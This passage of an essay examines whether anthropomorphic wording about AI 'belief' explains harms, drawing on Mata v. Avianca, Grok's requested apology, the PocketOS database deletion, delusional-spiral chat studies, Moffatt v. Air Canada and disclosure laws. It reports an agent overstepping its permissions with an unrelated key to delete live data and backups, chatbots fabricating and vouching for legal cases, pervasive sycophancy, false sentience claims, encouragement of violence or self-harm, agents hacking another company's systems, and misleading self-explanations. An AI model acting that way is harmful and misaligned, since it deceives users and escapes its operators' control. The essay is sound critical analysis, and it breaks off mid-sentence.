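Matching a chatbot's wording to its confidence also helps only as far as that confidence is accurate. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, written for Carnegie Mellon University, describes a test in which researchers asked people and four language models how well they expected to do at tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting the results of American football games. Both the people and the models tended to be overconfident. A chatbot that faithfully reported this kind of confidence would still lead its users to accept too many wrong answers.

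## Harms to users and how far confusion about belief explains them

Participants in these experiments lost little or nothing when they accepted a wrong answer, but losses outside the laboratory can be serious. Confusion about belief explains a loss only if the person credited the system with something it lacked, such as sincerity, and would otherwise have acted differently. Researchers can test this only roughly in real cases, because they cannot rerun them with different wording.

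### Invented court cases

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. The judge, Castel (2023), recounts in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* that Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed earlier decisions that extended the deadline, but his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. So he turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used before. He first told it to "argue" that the deadline was extended, then asked for case law, and later typed "show me more cases". ChatGPT summarized decisions that did not exist, and Schwartz cited them in a document that his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed on 1 March 2023.

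Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cases. The court couldn't find them either and ordered LoDuca to supply copies. On 25 April he filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One of them, "Varghese", began as a claim about a man's death but later described another man's complaint about an overbooked flight.

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case and whether the others were fake. It answered that they were real and that he could find them in the main legal databases. A colleague who gave that answer would be vouching for the cases, and her reputation would suffer if she was wrong. When ChatGPT "says" a case exists, it does not follow that anything has checked or means what it says, though the inference is tempting.

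It is unclear whether Schwartz made this inference, because he gave two accounts. In May he swore that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", as if he had believed it. In June he said that he had asked ChatGPT only after 4 May, when the court threatened LoDuca with sanctions. By then, he said, he already suspected that the case was invented, and the reply confirmed it. Castel treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith. If the June account is true, the assurance came too late to cause either filing. It may have contributed if the May account is true, but Schwartz had also searched for Varghese himself and failed to find it.

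Schwartz's reasons for trusting ChatGPT had little to do with whether it had a mind. He had heard about it from press reports and relatives, and assumed that it was "like a super search engine". When his opponents couldn't find the cases, he supposed that ChatGPT had found them somewhere obscure. Search engines sometimes return unreliable documents but don't normally make them up. Schwartz had an obvious motive to present himself as naive, and Castel disbelieved parts of his story. The opinion also doesn't record which press reports he had read, so we can't tell whether human-like descriptions influenced him.

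LoDuca's mistake was to trust Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. He assumed Schwartz's research was reliable, so he read none of the cases. Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

Courts have since dealt with many similar filings. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, began collecting decisions about AI-invented material in April 2025, and had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had logged 117 in the fourth, a pace that would give about 200 for the quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools for the decline, and doesn't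 consider the total large.

His database can include only the invented cases that somebody noticed. But if he is right about the cause of the decline, the harm fell because the programs invented fewer cases, and users may understand the programs no better than before. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. People without lawyers may not know how to check a citation, which could explain their mistakes whatever they think a chatbot is.

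A lawyer can cite an invented case in court without having talked to a chatbot. A blog post by guestposter (2026), *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*, quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in England. The Guardian understood that the case came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Such a response usually has no name or personality, and people see it where they expect search results.

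### Apologies and confessions

In late December 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, generated a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request and shared it on the social network X. A note then appeared on Grok's account expressing deep regret and saying that xAI was reviewing the matter. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* records that Newsweek ran a headline to the effect of "Grok Apologizes", while Reuters used "Grok says".

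Grok wrote the note after a user asked it to "write a heartfelt apology note that explains what happened". Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) reports that someone else asked for "a defiant non-apology", and Grok produced a note that dismissed the image as "just pixels". The notes differed because the requests did, so neither is good evidence of whether Grok felt remorse.

When a person apologises, we usually infer that she knows what she did, thinks it was wrong and means to do better. We are less confident if somebody made her do it. Castel declined to order the lawyers in Mata's case to apologise because "a compelled apology is not a sincere apology".

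Readers of the Grok stories might well have also wrongly concluded that xAI had admitted a fault and was working on it. Another post on Grok's account read, "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, attributed this to Grok and wrote that it was "searching for solutions". xAI had been silent for days and had not posted the apology, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology”* (2026). Several days later, a *Wired* review cited by Techdirt found that Grok was still publishing images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress, at least 90 of them in under five minutes.

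Public wording probably had a large effect here. Someone who saw the apology on X could look up the request that had produced it, unlike someone who saw only a headline. The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls* (2026) mentions the request only in passing. The Ars Technica article puts "apology" in quotation marks but still begins with the claim that Grok "admitted" to generating the images.

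Still, nobody seems to have measured what readers concluded. Some may have read "Grok says" the way they would read "the website says", and taken the note for a company statement. They would have been wrong about xAI without attributing any mental state to Grok.

In April 2026, the press also reported a confession by an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer) that had deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain, it produced a statement that included "I guessed instead of verifying". Live Science used the word "confesses" in the headline of *'I violated every principle I was given'*, but the article warns that such systems generate text from patterns and don't truly understand the consequences of what they do.

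Some of the confession was easy to check, such as the agent's accurate "admission" that it had acted without permission. But its claim that it had "guessed" was about its internal processing, which Crane could not check by asking it. The confession also left out much of what he needed to know to prevent another accident. The agent had found a digital key in an unrelated file, and the hosting company, Railway, let anyone with that key delete data without confirming the command. The backups were stored so close to the database that the same command erased them. Crane blamed the industry for connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards. Railway later said it had restored the data.

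### When a model explains itself

A model's explanation of its answer may not describe how it reached that answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that asking for an explanation may change the answer, which makes it hard to separate the decision from the explanation. A model can also give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice.

But an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't come from anything like human introspection. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations help to predict what a model will do next. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then had to predict the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without seeing the explanation and once after seeing it. Mayne and colleagues measured how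 much the explanation helped as

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors (0.09 / 0.30), so the gain is 30%. The gain is negative if the explanation misleads the predictor more often than it helps.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and found gains of 11 to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

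However, about 5 to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next answer wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve into the men, so the stated principle could not have been the whole reason for its choices.

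A model's explanation is therefore some evidence of how it will behave, but no evidence that it feels remorse. The results may not apply to lay users, because models made the predictions. The explanations tested were also given alongside an answer, whereas Crane's agent explained itself after an accident, to a man who plainly thought it had done something wrong.

### Agreement, dependence and delusion

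Chatbots often agree with users, and users may take this agreement for a considered opinion. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported, or whose relatives reported, that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. One user asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted the message into new conversations. According to the chatbot's replies, this had caused "emergent behavior" and the user had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

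If a friend with relevant expertise praised a user's idea, the user could assume that she had thought about it and would have objected if it were nonsense. The user cannot safely assume this of a chatbot, because training can make it likely to agree whatever the idea's merits. Moore and colleagues found signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement, in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages, so a chatbot's praise is very weak evidence that an idea is good.

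The chatbots also misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of theirs. These percentages are approximate because a language model did most of the classifying. Moore and colleagues checked 560 of its classifications by hand. The model's agreement with the researchers was 0.57, and the researchers' agreement with each other was 0.61, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

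The chatbots' own replies, one in five of which claimed sentience, explain these users' ideas more directly than anything in a newspaper. But we can't tell from these logs whether the chatbots' claims caused the delusions. Claims of sentience and declarations of love were much more common in longer conversations, and Moore and colleagues accept that they could either prolong a conversation or result from its length. The study also had no comparison group. If chatbots flatter unharmed users just as much, flattery alone can't explain why these 19 people came to harm.

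People had delusions about machines long before chatbots. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper on patients who believed in an "influencing machine", which might have invisible wires running to the patient's bed. This delusion did not depend on anyone describing the machine in human-like terms. For someone prone to delusions, the conviction that a chatbot is conscious may be a symptom of illness more than a misunderstanding about technology. A chatbot could still make the delusions worse because, unlike the imaginary machine, it can reply and agree.

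One participant believed that AI was sentient, was in love with the chatbot, and died by suicide while messaging it. The log shows what this person wrote and what the chatbot replied, but we can't tell from it whether the person would have lived without the chatbot. Moore and colleagues also found that when users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases. In a small number of cases, it encouraged self-harm. Such replies could harm even someone who knows that a program produced them, so correcting users' ideas about machine belief would not make the replies safe.

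Clinical evidence is limited too. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes that identified 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health. They also cite a randomised trial in which people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than on a waiting list. Supportive conversation with a machine is evidently not harmful in itself.

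In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. Until a court has tested the evidence, these allegations don't establish that ChatGPT caused the harm, let alone that the cause was a mistaken idea about what ChatGPT believes.

People can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot without thinking that it has beliefs. They may keep returning because it is always available and never replies impatiently. Bender and Inie note that frequent romantic conversations with chatbots are associated with higher levels of depression and lower life satisfaction, but unhappy people may also be more likely to seek out such conversations.

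### Blaming the system

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. It answered that he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and told a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal understood this to suggest, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

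The false inference in the Air Canada case is that because the chatbot "told" the passenger something, the chatbot is answerable for it. The passenger did not need to infer this, or to think that the chatbot believed anything, because he was relying on a company's website for information about its own fares. Air Canada's lawyers could have made the argument because it might save their client money, even if they were not confused about machines.

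Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that human-like language makes such arguments easier. Saying "the AI makes a decision" can blur the difference between a program producing an output and someone deciding to use it. Suppose a benefits office rejects every applicant to whom a program gives a fraud-risk score above 0.7. "The AI refused her" leaves out whoever chose that limit and whoever decided that the score should determine the outcome. Brookings adds that companies can benefit from this vagueness, because saying that a company "configured, tested, and deployed" a model makes responsibility clearer than saying that the model "decided".

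This is a good reason to write laws and contracts carefully, but it isn't evidence that human-like wording has changed who gets the blame. The research Brookings cites is mostly about trust, reliance and attachment. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, human-like wording made no detectable difference to how much responsibility readers assigned to the AI. Brookings also acknowledges that many state laws already specify who must test and monitor these systems.

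Courts have not been easy to mislead in this way. Schwartz said ChatGPT had "assured" him, partly to share the blame with it, but Castel still held the lawyers responsible. News readers may be easier to mislead. When stories described Grok as apologising and promising repairs, readers could overlook that xAI had not commented.

### Which harms the confusion explains best

Of the four harms, confusion about belief best explains the misreading of apologies and confessions. An apology expresses what someone thinks about their own conduct, so a person who takes a program's apology as sincere assumes the program has such thoughts. This is also the only harm in which public wording played a visible part, although the effect of that wording on readers is unknown.

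Delusion and dependence rank second by how far confusion about belief explains them, though they would rank first by severity. Some of the users plainly thought that the chatbot was conscious, and praise is more persuasive if it seems to come from an independent judge. But the chatbots' output, and in some cases illness, may explain the belief that a chatbot is conscious better than any public description does.

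The third harm is invented court cases. ChatGPT's assurance could have misled someone who took it as sincere, but Schwartz said he had mistaken a text generator for a search engine, and he might have done the same with a program that never said "I".

The last harm is shifted blame. Air Canada had a financial reason to deny responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer, and it could have denied responsibility for a human contractor in much the same way.

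### Expecting too little of a model

Warnings against human-like language can also mislead people. Techdirt tells its readers that Grok "has no sense of what is happening", and Brookings writes that AI systems don't possess intent or understanding. Even if both statements are true, a reader might wrongly conclude that a model's behaviour has no consistent pattern or purpose. Smolin and Wilder found that the most capable models give consistent answers to reworded questions. Agents can also pursue a task through several steps.

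The agent at PocketOS, for example, was working in a test version of the software when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting some stored data, using the key from the unrelated file. Someone who thought of the agent only as a program that predicts words might see no reason to keep that key out of its reach. She would be more likely to lock the key away if she asked what a determined assistant might try, which she could do without supposing that the agent wanted anything in the human sense.

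Crane may have expected too much of the agent. He had given it explicit safety rules and may have assumed it would follow them as a conscientious employee would. The accident therefore doesn't show that he expected too little of it. To use such an agent safely, people have to expect it to pursue a goal without expecting it to have the commitment that would make a person trustworthy.

A user who expects too little may also ignore useful explanations. Suppose a model mentions the patient's age when explaining its answer about heart disease. A nurse who dismisses the explanation as meaningless text has no reason to check whether the model would answer differently for a younger patient. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest she should check, since such explanations often help predict the model's other answers.

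It is hard to find a documented case of someone being harmed by hearing that models have no beliefs or goals. The closest case is Schwartz, who thought that a website "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". He underestimated what the program could do, but nothing suggests that he got this idea from a warning about human-like language.

### Seeing people as language models

Capraro suggests another possible harm, which he calls LLMorphism, the biased belief that human thinking works like a large language model. People who see a program talk like a person may infer that people think like the program. They can then easily describe themselves with words such as "prompting" and "pattern completion". Capraro accepts that some comparisons are fair, because people do predict things and recombine what they have learned. The mistake is to treat these similarities as a full account of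 how people think.

He suggests several possible consequences. Employers might see their staff as producers of text and find it easier to justify replacing them. A doctor might pay too much attention to what a patient says and miss how ill she looks. People might also hold each other less responsible if they came to see actions as output that followed from earlier input.

Capraro presents all of this as hypothesis and says there is no direct evidence yet of how common the belief is or what effects it has. Measuring the belief would be difficult because someone who says she "hallucinated" a meeting may only be joking.

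## Changing the words, marking them or explaining them

Writers who want to avoid misleading the public about what a model "believes" can replace the word. They can also keep it but mark it as unusual, for example with quotation marks, in the hope that readers won't imagine a human mind. A third option is to leave the wording alone and explain to people how language models work, so that even those who see a mind in a chatbot will check its answers.

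### Replacing the words

The most detailed set of replacements comes from Nanna Inie, P. Zukerman and the linguist Emily Bender, who studied scientific texts, news articles and company blogs. In their *First Monday* article, which Glessmer summarises in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, they sort human-like wording into eight categories. Four resemble those in Inie's 2024 study, and the others are products of thinking ("skills"), emotions ("struggles"), human roles ("tutor"), and names and pronouns.

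Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, turn this research into a method for everyday writing. A writer first notices a human-like word, then finds an alternative, then practises until the alternative becomes a habit. A good alternative describes what people build or use the system to do, makes people rather than the system the ones who act, and avoids grand metaphors about thinking. Some of their substitutes work better than others:

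| Usual wording | Substitute | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are good at… | Chatbots are good for… | The question becomes what people can use them for |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT | Readers no longer learn whether it helped |
| Hallucination | Undesirable output | Readers no longer learn that the output is false, since a rude reply is also undesirable |
| AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator | The name now includes a criticism |

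Bender and Inie defend the term "undesirable output" by arguing that a model produces good and bad text in the same way, so the difference exists only for the people who interpret it. The process is the same, but researchers using probes have found that a model's internal states differ between true and false statements of simple fact. A substitute term can therefore imply a doubtful claim about the system, as the original word did.

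Their list of substitutes for thinking words has no entry for "believe", so a writer has to work from the general advice. Two real headlines give an idea of how this goes. The Hill's was "Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls". Swapping the vocabulary gives:

> Musk's conversation simulator Grok outputs apology after outputting sexualized image of young girls

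This no longer suggests remorse, but a reader could still think that Elon Musk's company xAI had written the apology. Making a person the one who acts gives a better result:

> User has Musk's conversation simulator output apology for sexualized image of young girls

Readers now learn the most important fact that the original left out, that somebody requested the apology. But "Grok apologizes after user tells it to" would convey this just as well in familiar words, so the new vocabulary contributes little. The advice to make people the actors also needs care. "User generates sexualized image with Grok" is accurate, but it leaves out xAI, whose safeguards failed to stop the image.

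The other headline is Quanta's "New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts". A replacement might be:

> New research tests whether language models' outputs about their own calculations are accurate

This version no longer presupposes that models have thoughts. It also loses part of the question, because "know" implies that accuracy is not an accident. A model could describe its own calculations correctly just because its training text included articles about language models. To keep that part, the writer would have to ask in the headline whether the model's descriptions depend on the calculations they describe, and few people would click on that headline.

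Bender and Inie admit that their rephrasings can be clunky and longer than the originals, but they think it can be good for writers to have to stop and consider what a technology does. Guillaud (2026), in *Désanthropomorphiser l’IA*, finds the proposal stimulating but hard to carry out. He thinks its great merit is that it shows how far the industry has set the terms of the discussion.

There is little evidence that replacing human-like words with plain ones would protect lay users. Inie and colleagues and Hou and colleagues compared the two in experiments where half of the texts used plain wording, and neither group found a clear overall benefit from it. A newspaper that changed its verbs for years might have more effect, but nobody has tested this under controlled conditions.

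Replacing human-like terms might do more for researchers. Ibrahim and Cheng argue that these terms carry assumptions that narrow what researchers try. For example, developers usually split text into word-like pieces, which makes sense to people but leaves models sensitive to spelling errors. Models that process raw bytes instead have shown promise in fixing this. Similarly, a model can work through a problem in its internal numbers without writing out steps in English as a person might. Changing the vocabulary alone would not produce such ideas, because researchers can say "output" and still assume that the human method is best.

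*The Language Labyrinth* (2023) makes an earlier and partly stricter proposal to replace words like "recognition" and "memory" and drop "agency" and "autonomy" altogether. It acknowledges a drawback for scientists, whose grant applications have to sound innovative and important to society.

### The case for keeping human words

In August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published what he called a plain English account of a security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of OpenAI's agents had acted together across both companies' systems. Patel wrote that the agents formed "civilizations", "felt" time passing and "wanted" things. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) describes the argument that followed.

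Anil Seth, who studies consciousness, called Patel's account "dangerously misleading", although he agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that developers need much better ways of testing and containing them. Henry Shevlin, the philosopher who thinks belief comes in degrees, warned instead that thinking of these systems just as tools encourages people to imagine them as "far more inert, passive, and dumb than they really are". An OpenAI researcher known as Roon thought that picturing "guys living in computers" would prepare people for the future better than avoiding such comparisons at all costs.

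One argument for keeping human words is that people can use them to make short, useful predictions. Smolin and Wilder's results support this for "believes", at least for the most capable models and yes-or-no questions. "Wants" can be useful in the same way. If a manager hears that an agent wants to clear an error, she can predict that it will try another method when the first one fails. A description of the agent's internal calculations would not help her predict this.

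Plain words can also lead people to wrong conclusions. "Automation" and "tool" suggest something that does the same job reliably every time. In Chen and colleagues' first study, people who saw language models presented as tools reported more trust than those who saw them presented as companions. One of Inie and colleagues' participants apparently didn't realize that an email assistant was an AI because it was described in plain words.

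The business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quotes, uses "thinks" and "understands" metaphorically and does not believe that current systems have consciousness or emotions. He keeps the human words because he finds AI easiest to work with if you treat it "like an alien person rather than a human-built machine". Calling it "alien" is a sensible warning not to expect too much similarity to humans, but a headline with "the AI thinks" omits that warning.

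The defenders of human words fear that people will overlook a danger. Critics reply that these words also distort people's sense of risk, and fear that people will worry about the wrong danger. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that such language misdirects public concern and derails policy, and that both the panic about rogue minds and the utopian hype rest on flawed metaphors. Davis tells journalists in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, published in a trade magazine for the press, that attributing motives and emotions to machines can make them seem more threatening than they are. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) add in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* that such language lets large technology companies control the debate about regulation.

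Both fears can be justified, because only some of Patel's words help readers predict what an agent will do. "Wanted" helps them predict that it will persist. "Giddy with excitement", another phrase that Seth objected to, doesn't help them predict anything more than "kept going" would. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asked researchers to drop words like "suicide" for the shutdown of agents. That seems right, since the word adds a suggestion of despair or sacrifice, and "the agent stopped itself so that others could continue" describes the event well enough. A reasonable test of a word is whether readers would predict the system's behaviour less well without it.

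Another complaint in the same debate, made by Matthew Kenney, was that human-like language shifts blame from the company to the machine. Kenney summed up the incident as "OpenAI built a system that hacked HF". The system does the hacking in his sentence, but responsibility is still clear because he names the company. Naming the people responsible seems to matter more than avoiding active verbs.

Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" as a compromise for a system that can pursue goals with some autonomy but whose goals and limits come from human design and use. The term is less vivid than "civilization" and less reassuring than "tool". It doesn't indicate how well the system does its task, so a writer would still have to report that separately. More generally, Freire and colleagues want descriptions to name the particular capacity a system has been shown to have.

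### Marking the words

Writers can keep the short, familiar word and mark it to try to block unwanted inferences. Quotation marks are the easiest way to do this, but readers can't tell from them which part of the meaning to drop. In "Claude's 'thoughts'", the marks could mean that Anthropic used the word, that the thoughts are unconscious, or that the writer finds the whole idea silly. Listeners also can't hear the marks when somebody reads a headline aloud.

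Terms like Chalmers's "quasi-belief" and Schwitzgebel's "belief*" have definitions, so a specialist can look up exactly what the speaker is claiming. A lay reader who hasn't seen the definition might take a quasi-belief to be a hesitant belief, like a suspicion. Speakers would still say "quasi" aloud, but Schwitzgebel expects them to stop pronouncing the asterisk and thinks this would be forgivable.

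Whether dropping the asterisk would do harm depends on what someone has checked. If a robot fully meets Schwitzgebel's conditions and someone says without the asterisk that it believes the pills are in the drawer, listeners may wrongly assume that it is conscious, but most of their practical expectations will be correct. A high score from a probe doesn't show that any of those conditions are met. If the researcher drops the asterisk in that case, or had no grounds for even the asterisked word, listeners will expect consistency that nobody has tested. The remark is therefore a much better defence of everyday talk about capable robots than of headlines about model internals.

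Marking can also continue indefinitely. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satire by Jessica on a statistics blog, a speaker mentions a model's beliefs and someone objects. The speaker tries "subjective distributions", "belief-like representation" and "pseudo-probability representations", but somebody in the audience objects to each, and the talk ends with the speaker still trying to state the results. Jessica explains in the comments that the real speaker who inspired the post was in a bind, because "belief distribution" is the conventional term in decision theory.

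One reader of that post proposed a short statement explaining that the terms come from methods for studying people and that models don't have beliefs "in the same sense as humans do". Another pointed out that the problems with the substitutes are mostly technical and concern specialists, while "belief" invites people in general to think of the model as a person. Together these comments suggest that a short explanation is enough in a seminar, where further objections waste time, but that in a news story the explanation has to be part of the claim, because readers may see only the headline.

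### Describing the chatbot as playing a character

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested marking such words differently, by describing a chatbot as playing a character. In the same way, one might say that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer without attributing that belief to the actor.

They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A person who says she has thought of an object has one in mind, and her answers depend on it. A chatbot can print the same sentence without having chosen an object. If the user gives up and asks for the answer, the chatbot names an object that fits its earlier replies, but if the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. So "the chatbot is thinking of an object" is false, but "the chatbot is playing someone who is thinking of an object"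 describes the conversation well.

The role-play description also explains Grok's two notes about the sexualised image, because one user asked for an apologetic character and another for a defiant one. Readers who understood this could see that the apology was no guide to xAI's plans, without having to decide whether a machine can feel remorse.

But the comparison with an actor can create a new misunderstanding. An actor has beliefs of her own and knows that she is pretending, so readers may imagine a hidden self behind the character, with secret opinions. Shanahan and colleagues denied that there is a true voice underneath. Saying that a model is "only playing a role" can also make its actions sound harmless, even though an agent playing a determined assistant can actually delete a company's database. Shanahan and colleagues warned that a role-playing system can do real damage if it can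 act in the world.

Researchers could easily test whether the description helps lay readers by showing some "Grok apologised" and others "Grok played a sorry character", then asking both groups what xAI had promised to do. Without such a test, the case for the description rests on how well it fits examples like these.

### What newsrooms and companies advise

The Associated Press, whose stylebook many American newsrooms follow, added a chapter on AI in 2023. It advises journalists to avoid language that attributes human characteristics to these systems and not to use "he" or "she" for them. It explains that the systems don't have thoughts or feelings but can give the impression that they do. This advice is closer to replacing the words than to marking them. Nobody enforces it, and stories about chatbots that "confess" and "apologise" have appeared since.

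Anthropic has taken the opposite approach with Claude. Its January 2026 constitution describes Claude in words normally reserved for humans, such as "wisdom", because the company thinks that Claude's reasoning probably draws on human concepts and that some human-like qualities may be desirable. But the company also wants Claude never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

Guillaud reports that Amanda Askell, who is responsible for Claude's personality, argues that a chatbot should be human-like enough to explain its limits and refuse a dangerous request. She points out that a wrench never tells anyone not to build something. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman disagrees. He thinks chatbots could provide information without chatter, as a map application gives directions without asking why the user is making the trip.

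Askell's argument is stronger as a defence of refusals than of personality. A cash machine can refuse a withdrawal and print the reason without having a name or saying "I". But a general chatbot gets far more varied requests and may need something closer to conversation to explain its refusals. This dispute is about human-like design, and resolving it would not settle whether a journalist should write "Claude believes".

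### Explaining how models work

A short lesson is the easiest kind of explanation to provide, but it may not be enough. Chen and colleagues' machine video did not reduce reliance overall, though its viewers became more wary of answers that contradicted themselves. This suggests that lessons should focus on what users can check. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for a court case and then can't find it in a database has a reason to check the next citation.

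Tully and colleagues found that people who know less about AI are more open to using it, so companies may not want their customers to learn too much. Bender and Inie complain that Tully and colleagues used this finding to argue against educating the public. Bender and Inie see clearer language as a way to teach people about AI so that they can decide for themselves whether to use it.

Knowing the facts may not stop people from responding socially to language models. Freire and colleagues use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud. People can still see the face when they know it is only a cloud, so it is plausible that explanation has limits here too. But the analogy doesn't cover what people do because of the impression, such as asking a model for medical advice. A lesson could improve how people use language models even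 if they still have the impression of a mind.

Another approach is to build some of the explanation into the product's interface. Cheng and Murthy (2026), in *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, observe that chatbots look like messaging apps, with turns and pauses for "thinking". In January 2026, the warning that Claude is an AI and can make mistakes was in the smallest type on its screen. They want designers to use comparisons that highlight how models differ from people. One existing example is a music generator inside a boombox, which users treat as an object. Another is a mechanical parrot that sits on the user's shoulder as a reminder that the words are imitation.

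So and colleagues also propose animations that show users something about how a model works while they wait for its reply. They concede that such designs can make a product less convenient, but cite research in which showing people several responses encouraged critical thinking and reduced over-reliance. Several responses could help even someone who thinks the chatbot has a mind, because if the responses disagree, at least one must be wrong. The animations and parrots are a design provocation, and nobody has shown that they prevent mistakes. A parrot could also lead users to underestimate a chatbot, which may be able to check a timetable or delete a database.

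### Reminders that the user is talking to a machine

A reminder can change behaviour a great deal when people would otherwise think they were talking to a person. In a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, a financial company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. Chatbots that did not say they were machines sold as much as skilled employees. When the chatbot said so at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

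Most users of ChatGPT or Claude already know that they are talking to a program, so a reminder gives them no new information. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted privacy to talk to it. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) lists ways to make a chatbot's output less human-like, some of which nobody has properly tested. A 2022 set of rules, for instance, barred a model from claiming a body, feelings or a life history, but the researchers did not measure how people then saw the model or whether the rules prevented harm. Removing "I" has been tested more, and in Cohn and colleagues' experiments it made no overall difference to how human or accurate the system seemed.

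Reminders might also hurt some people. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that repeatedly reminding lonely people that the chatbot they confide in isn't human could add to their distress. They did not run a trial, and the effect probably differs between people. A reminder might help a user who is starting to think her chatbot is conscious, but upset a lonely user who doesn't believe that.

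Lawmakers have nevertheless made reminders their main response:

| Law | What the provider must do | When | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Tell users clearly that a companion chatbot is artificial and not human, if a reasonable person could be misled | For users it knows are minors, always, with a reminder at least every three hours during a continuing conversation | January 2026 |
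| European Union, AI Act, Article 50(1) | Design systems that interact with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | By the first interaction | August 2026 |
| China, interim measures on human-like interactive AI services | Tell users prominently that they are interacting with AI and not a person | With a further reminder about the time after two hours of continuous use | July 2026 |

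These rules have important exceptions. The California law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations, but not those that a business uses only for customer service. Its three-hour reminder must also suggest taking a break. Under the European rule, the need for a notice depends on what is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", so a service that everyone knows to be a chatbot may not need one. The Chinese measures cover only services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally.

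These provisions address only a small part of human-like design, since a chatbot can display a notice that it is an AI and then print "I believe in you" in the next line. They do not regulate how a newspaper, a researcher or a press release describes a model. Another Californian law, AB 489, does restrict some descriptions. Since January 2026 it has barred companies from using terms, in an AI system or its advertising, that falsely imply that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. It would apply to "your AI doctor" in some advertisements, but not to "the model believes".

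Brookings warns that describing an output as a system's "judgement" in a statute can weaken the accountability of the people who use the system. Replacing such words has a clear advantage in legislation, because courts read definitions closely and statutes don't need to be catchy.

### Rewriting "the model believes P but says not-P"

Suppose a city offers drivers a chatbot with instructions to keep them calm, and it prints "The bridge is open" when the bridge is closed. Researchers train a probe on the model's internals, and the probe classifies "The bridge is closed" as true. They write in their summary that the model believes the bridge is closed but says that it is open.

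Lay readers could easily conclude that the chatbot knew the truth, decided to hide it and would have felt some conflict about doing so. None of this follows from the probe's score. To write something better, the researchers first have to list what they found. Suppose the probe was right about 95% of other sentences about roads, including sentences with "not", and that they have not yet tested whether the model uses the state that the probe reads. A version for the public could then be:

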